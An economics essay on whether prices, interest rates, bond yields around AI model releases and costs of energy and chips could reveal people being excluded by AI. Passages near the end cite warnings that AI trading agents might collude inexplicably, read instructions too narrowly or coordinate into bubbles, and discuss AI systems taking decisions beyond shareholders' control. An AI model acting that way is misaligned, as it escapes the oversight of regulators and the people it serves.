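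Suppose ten families would each pay up to $50 for one unit of electricity, and the local power station has ten units to sell. A data centre then arrives that would pay up to $120 for each unit. The price rises to just over $50, and the data centre gets all ten. The price might have risen as much if ten richer families had moved to the town. The original families may need heating more than the data centre needs computing, but their need affects the price only to the extent that they can pay. If AI-run companies held most of an economy's money, prices would mostly reflect what those companies wanted.

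### Share prices

A share is worth what investors will pay for a company's future profits, whoever its customers are. For a company whose dividends grow steadily, a standard formula is:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

Suppose a haulage company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, its dividends grow by 3% a year, and investors require a return of 8%. Each share is worth $100 (5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03)). If the company starts delivering to automated factories instead of supermarkets and earns the same profit, its shares are still worth $100. If the factories' orders raise dividend growth to 5%, the price rises to about $167. Share indices could therefore rise throughout the earlier ten-year example, in which GDP doubled while households consumed a tenth less.

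How much people gain from a rising stock index depends on whether they own the shares. National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* calculates that total US wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so families with few shares gained little from the boom. An index also excludes unlisted companies, which may include some of the most profitable AI firms.

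High prices for AI shares could even reflect investors' fear of exclusion. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models an economy with a small yearly chance of a sudden AI breakthrough. The breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). AI companies' dividends would grow fastest in that event, so investors buy their shares as a kind of insurance. If the yearly chance is 1%, they pay 26.5 times the annual dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. Most of this gap would disappear if they could also buy founders' stakes and shares in AI companies that haven't yet listed.

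AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns that a separate result, about blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The market evidence is also weak. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth or speculation could explain the difference. CNA's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, sees the AI investment boom as similar to earlier booms that ended in crashes.

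### Real interest rates

Real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, might be easier to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these rates would rise if investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer later or not to be alive to spend the money, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract lenders. Share prices are more ambiguous, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

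A simple version of the theory is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in many countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher growth expectations were associated with higher real interest rates. In an earlier version, posted in January 2023, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

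Human exclusion is neither of their two cases. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and for exclusion the important distinction is between growth in GDP and growth in people's consumption. The formula uses the consumption of the people who buy bonds. These invented cases assume that impatience is 1% and γ is 1:

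| What bond buyers expect | GDP growth | Growth in their consumption | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| A boom that everyone shares | 10% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Relative disempowerment | 10% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Absolute disempowerment | 10% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary growth and a risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Slow exclusion would therefore raise interest rates only if bond buyers' own consumption grew faster than before. Relative disempowerment would look like ordinary growth of 4% a year, and absolute disempowerment would look like stagnation. If the bond buyers were wealthy owners whose consumption grew by 10% a year, the interest rate would be 11% even if everyone else was getting poorer.

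More detailed models also predict both higher and lower interest rates. In a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that workers in this model fear for their wages and can't invest in risky assets, so they put as much as they can into safe ones. In an earlier paper by Maresca, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% because people rush to buy a stake in AI before it takes over most work.

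In the model with low rates, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. This widening gap would be a more specific warning than a low interest rate, since it would suggest that people who depended on wages were excluded from the boom. But nobody can observe expected returns on shares directly.

### Bond yields when AI companies release models

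Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors react to AI news. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields (annual returns) on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the 15-day window and 13% of the time for the 30-day window. A second method, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results.

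They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 releases, forecasters moved their typical date for general AI closer, and around 13 they moved it further away. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. The pattern held when any single date was dropped, but dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip designer Nvidia showed no clear reaction.

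If everyone shared the same risks, the results would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Added up over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would be about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this seems surprisingly large, and they set out other explanations:

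- People who buy safe bonds expect AI to reduce their own consumption, as in Maresca's model.
- AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain.
- Faster growth makes US government debt safer.

The first explanation is close to human exclusion, while the other two are compatible with rising consumption for everyone. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* supports the third, estimating that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. But the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against the third explanation. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle the question.

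Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though the releases could also differ in many other ways.

The general level of interest rates is also hard to interpret. National Memo reports that the 10-year Treasury rate rose by about a percentage point in the year to autumn 2026. Most commentators attributed the rise to AI spending, but the article suggests that investors may have expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep rates higher. According to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), data centre investment pushes rates up, but weak housing investment is offsetting the effect for now. Yields can fall for a few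 weeks around each model release and still rise over the year, because companies are borrowing throughout the year to build data centres.

### Goods that people and machines both need

The prices of energy, land and chips could show competition between people and machines more directly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an economy in which physical capital becomes the main limit on growth once AI can do people's thinking. Payments for human work, and even for AI services, then shrink relative to income from physical capital. People without much property could then struggle to afford anything that depends on scarce equipment or resources.

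Suppose a family earns $40,000 and spends 5% of it, or $2,000, on electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The family's income then doubles to $80,000 while the price of electricity triples to 60 cents. If the family still spends 5% of its income on electricity, it spends $4,000 and gets about 6,700 kilowatt-hours, a third less than before.

This family isn't necessarily worse off. It could keep using 10,000 kilowatt-hours for $6,000 and still have $74,000 for everything else, compared with $38,000 before. But suppose a poorer family earns $20,000 and spends $12,000 on energy, food and rent. If its income also doubles and the prices of all three triple, these essentials cost $36,000 and leave it $4,000 instead of $8,000. More generally, if other prices stay the same, any family that spent more than half its income on the goods that tripled in price can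 no longer afford everything it used to buy.

Computer prices are the clearest recent example of prices that AI has pushed up. After falling for decades, US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, which National Memo attributes to demand for chips. Data centres also compete with phones for memory chips. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that AI now takes about half of the available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%. It also expects about 180 million phones costing less than $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

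The forecast for cheap phones is the most relevant to human exclusion, because poorer buyers have the fewest alternatives. But memory makers had also cut investment after an earlier glut, and they can build more factories if prices stay high. Many people will keep their old phones longer, and some of the memory that phone makers can't get will run chatbots that people use.

The evidence on electricity is more mixed. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centres. It pays power stations to be available when demand is high. That payment rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $329 for the year starting in June 2026. Growing demand from data centres was a major cause, but old power stations were also closing, new ones were slow to connect, and PJM had changed how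 it judged power stations' reliability.

Household bills also depend on costs such as fuel, storm repairs and power lines. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew more, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. A new data centre can therefore lower its neighbours' bills where there is spare capacity, but raise them where there isn't.

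The AI boom can also affect people by competing for workers and finance. US housing construction fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth fall in seven quarters. National Memo describes widespread reports that builders can't find workers because of the boom, although the deportation of many workers has contributed. Mortgage rates also rose by more than a percentage point in a year. Although data centres don't buy houses, the boom will leave families short of homes if this continues.

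Land prices could fail to show that people are being priced out of using land. A field that earns $1,000 a year in rent is worth $20,000 if investors require a 5% return. If demand from data centres raises the rent to $2,000 while the required return rises to 10%, the field is still worth $20,000, but a farmer who rents it pays twice as much. For people who don't own land, rents are a better guide.

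### When nobody can interpret the traders

All these signals become less useful if nobody can tell why traders are buying or selling. Brunnermeier (2026) calls this problem "asymmetric understanding" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole. AI agents can learn how people think and react, but people may be unable to interpret or predict the agents.

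Suppose the price of wheat rises by 10%. People who know that traders usually buy wheat when they expect a bad harvest can infer that one is likely. If AI agents did the buying, the cause might be the weather, other agents' orders or a pattern that can't be described in human terms. In the slides for the talk, Brunnermeier adds that AI traders might collude in ways that people can't explain, or interpret their instructions too narrowly and give little weight to risk. The finance professor Itay Goldstein warns, according to CNA, that trading algorithms can learn to coordinate and create bubbles that end in crashes.

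In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund, and the results depended heavily on the type of AI. Investors that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Language models never withdrew when the investments were sound, but they behaved unpredictably when the fund's condition was middling. Anyone who saw only the withdrawals could easily have mistaken a healthy fund for a failing one.

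Brunnermeier proposes several remedies:

- separate some markets so that people can still trade if the AI-run ones fail
- give central banks simple, blunt rules that work even in bad cases
- have central banks act directly in credit markets when they can't rely on traders' reactions
- influence the goals of AI models while developers are building them
- include the structure of the AI market in stress tests

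Central banks might also reveal less about their plans. Vague hints wouldn't help, because AI agents could work out the rule behind them, so only truly random actions would stay unpredictable. Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026) reports another idea, separate press conferences for people and machines, which Brunnermeier thinks would only partly help.

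Some of these remedies would affect what prices can show. A market reserved for people would give a price based only on human demand, and a lasting gap between that price and the price in an AI-run market would be informative. But if central banks bought and sold more bonds directly, interest rates would be a weaker guide to what investors expect.

Brunnermeier describes the proposals as speculative preparation for an extreme scenario and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan questions whether the contest would be between people and AI, since people on both sides will have AI helping them. Regulators already deal with traders they don't fully understand by requiring collateral and limiting borrowing. Rajan also doubts that different models would all act alike. Three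 chatbots asked to improve "Mary had a little lamb" produced three different verses. That is weak evidence about trading, but Rajan's broader point that new policies need more experience and debate is reasonable.

### Which prices to watch

The best early warnings would come from comparing the prices of essentials with the incomes of poorer households. Some of these prices are known well in advance. In December 2025, for instance, PJM's auction set the payment to power stations for the year starting in June 2027 at about $333. But that price and the previous year's $329 were both at a temporary cap, so they couldn't show how severe the shortage was.

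Analysts also need to know how much each group is buying:

| Price | Households buy | Companies buy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Less | More | Companies are outbidding households |
| Up | Less | Less | Supply has fallen |
| Up | More | More | Both groups want more |
| Down | Less | More | Households have less money or want something else |

IDC's forecast fits the first row if phone buyers count as the households and data centres as the companies buying memory. National Memo reports that Americans consumed 13.6% less beef in the third quarter of 2026 than in late 2024, but that fall doesn't fit the row, because data centres don't buy beef and the US cattle herd was the smallest in decades.

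Share indices would be the most misleading signal, because they could rise with shared prosperity, with exclusion or with investors' fear of it. Long-term interest rates would be only slightly better. A fall in real rates during rapid growth would be a good reason to check who was consuming, but a rise would not be reassuring.

None of these prices would reliably reveal relative disempowerment, because people could lose control without anyone outbidding them for food or energy. The closest thing to a market price for control is the premium investors pay for shares with votes. If AI systems made every important decision and shareholders could no longer change them, this premium should disappear. But it is already tiny at some large companies, such as Alphabet, where the founders hold most of the votes, so it has little room to fall.
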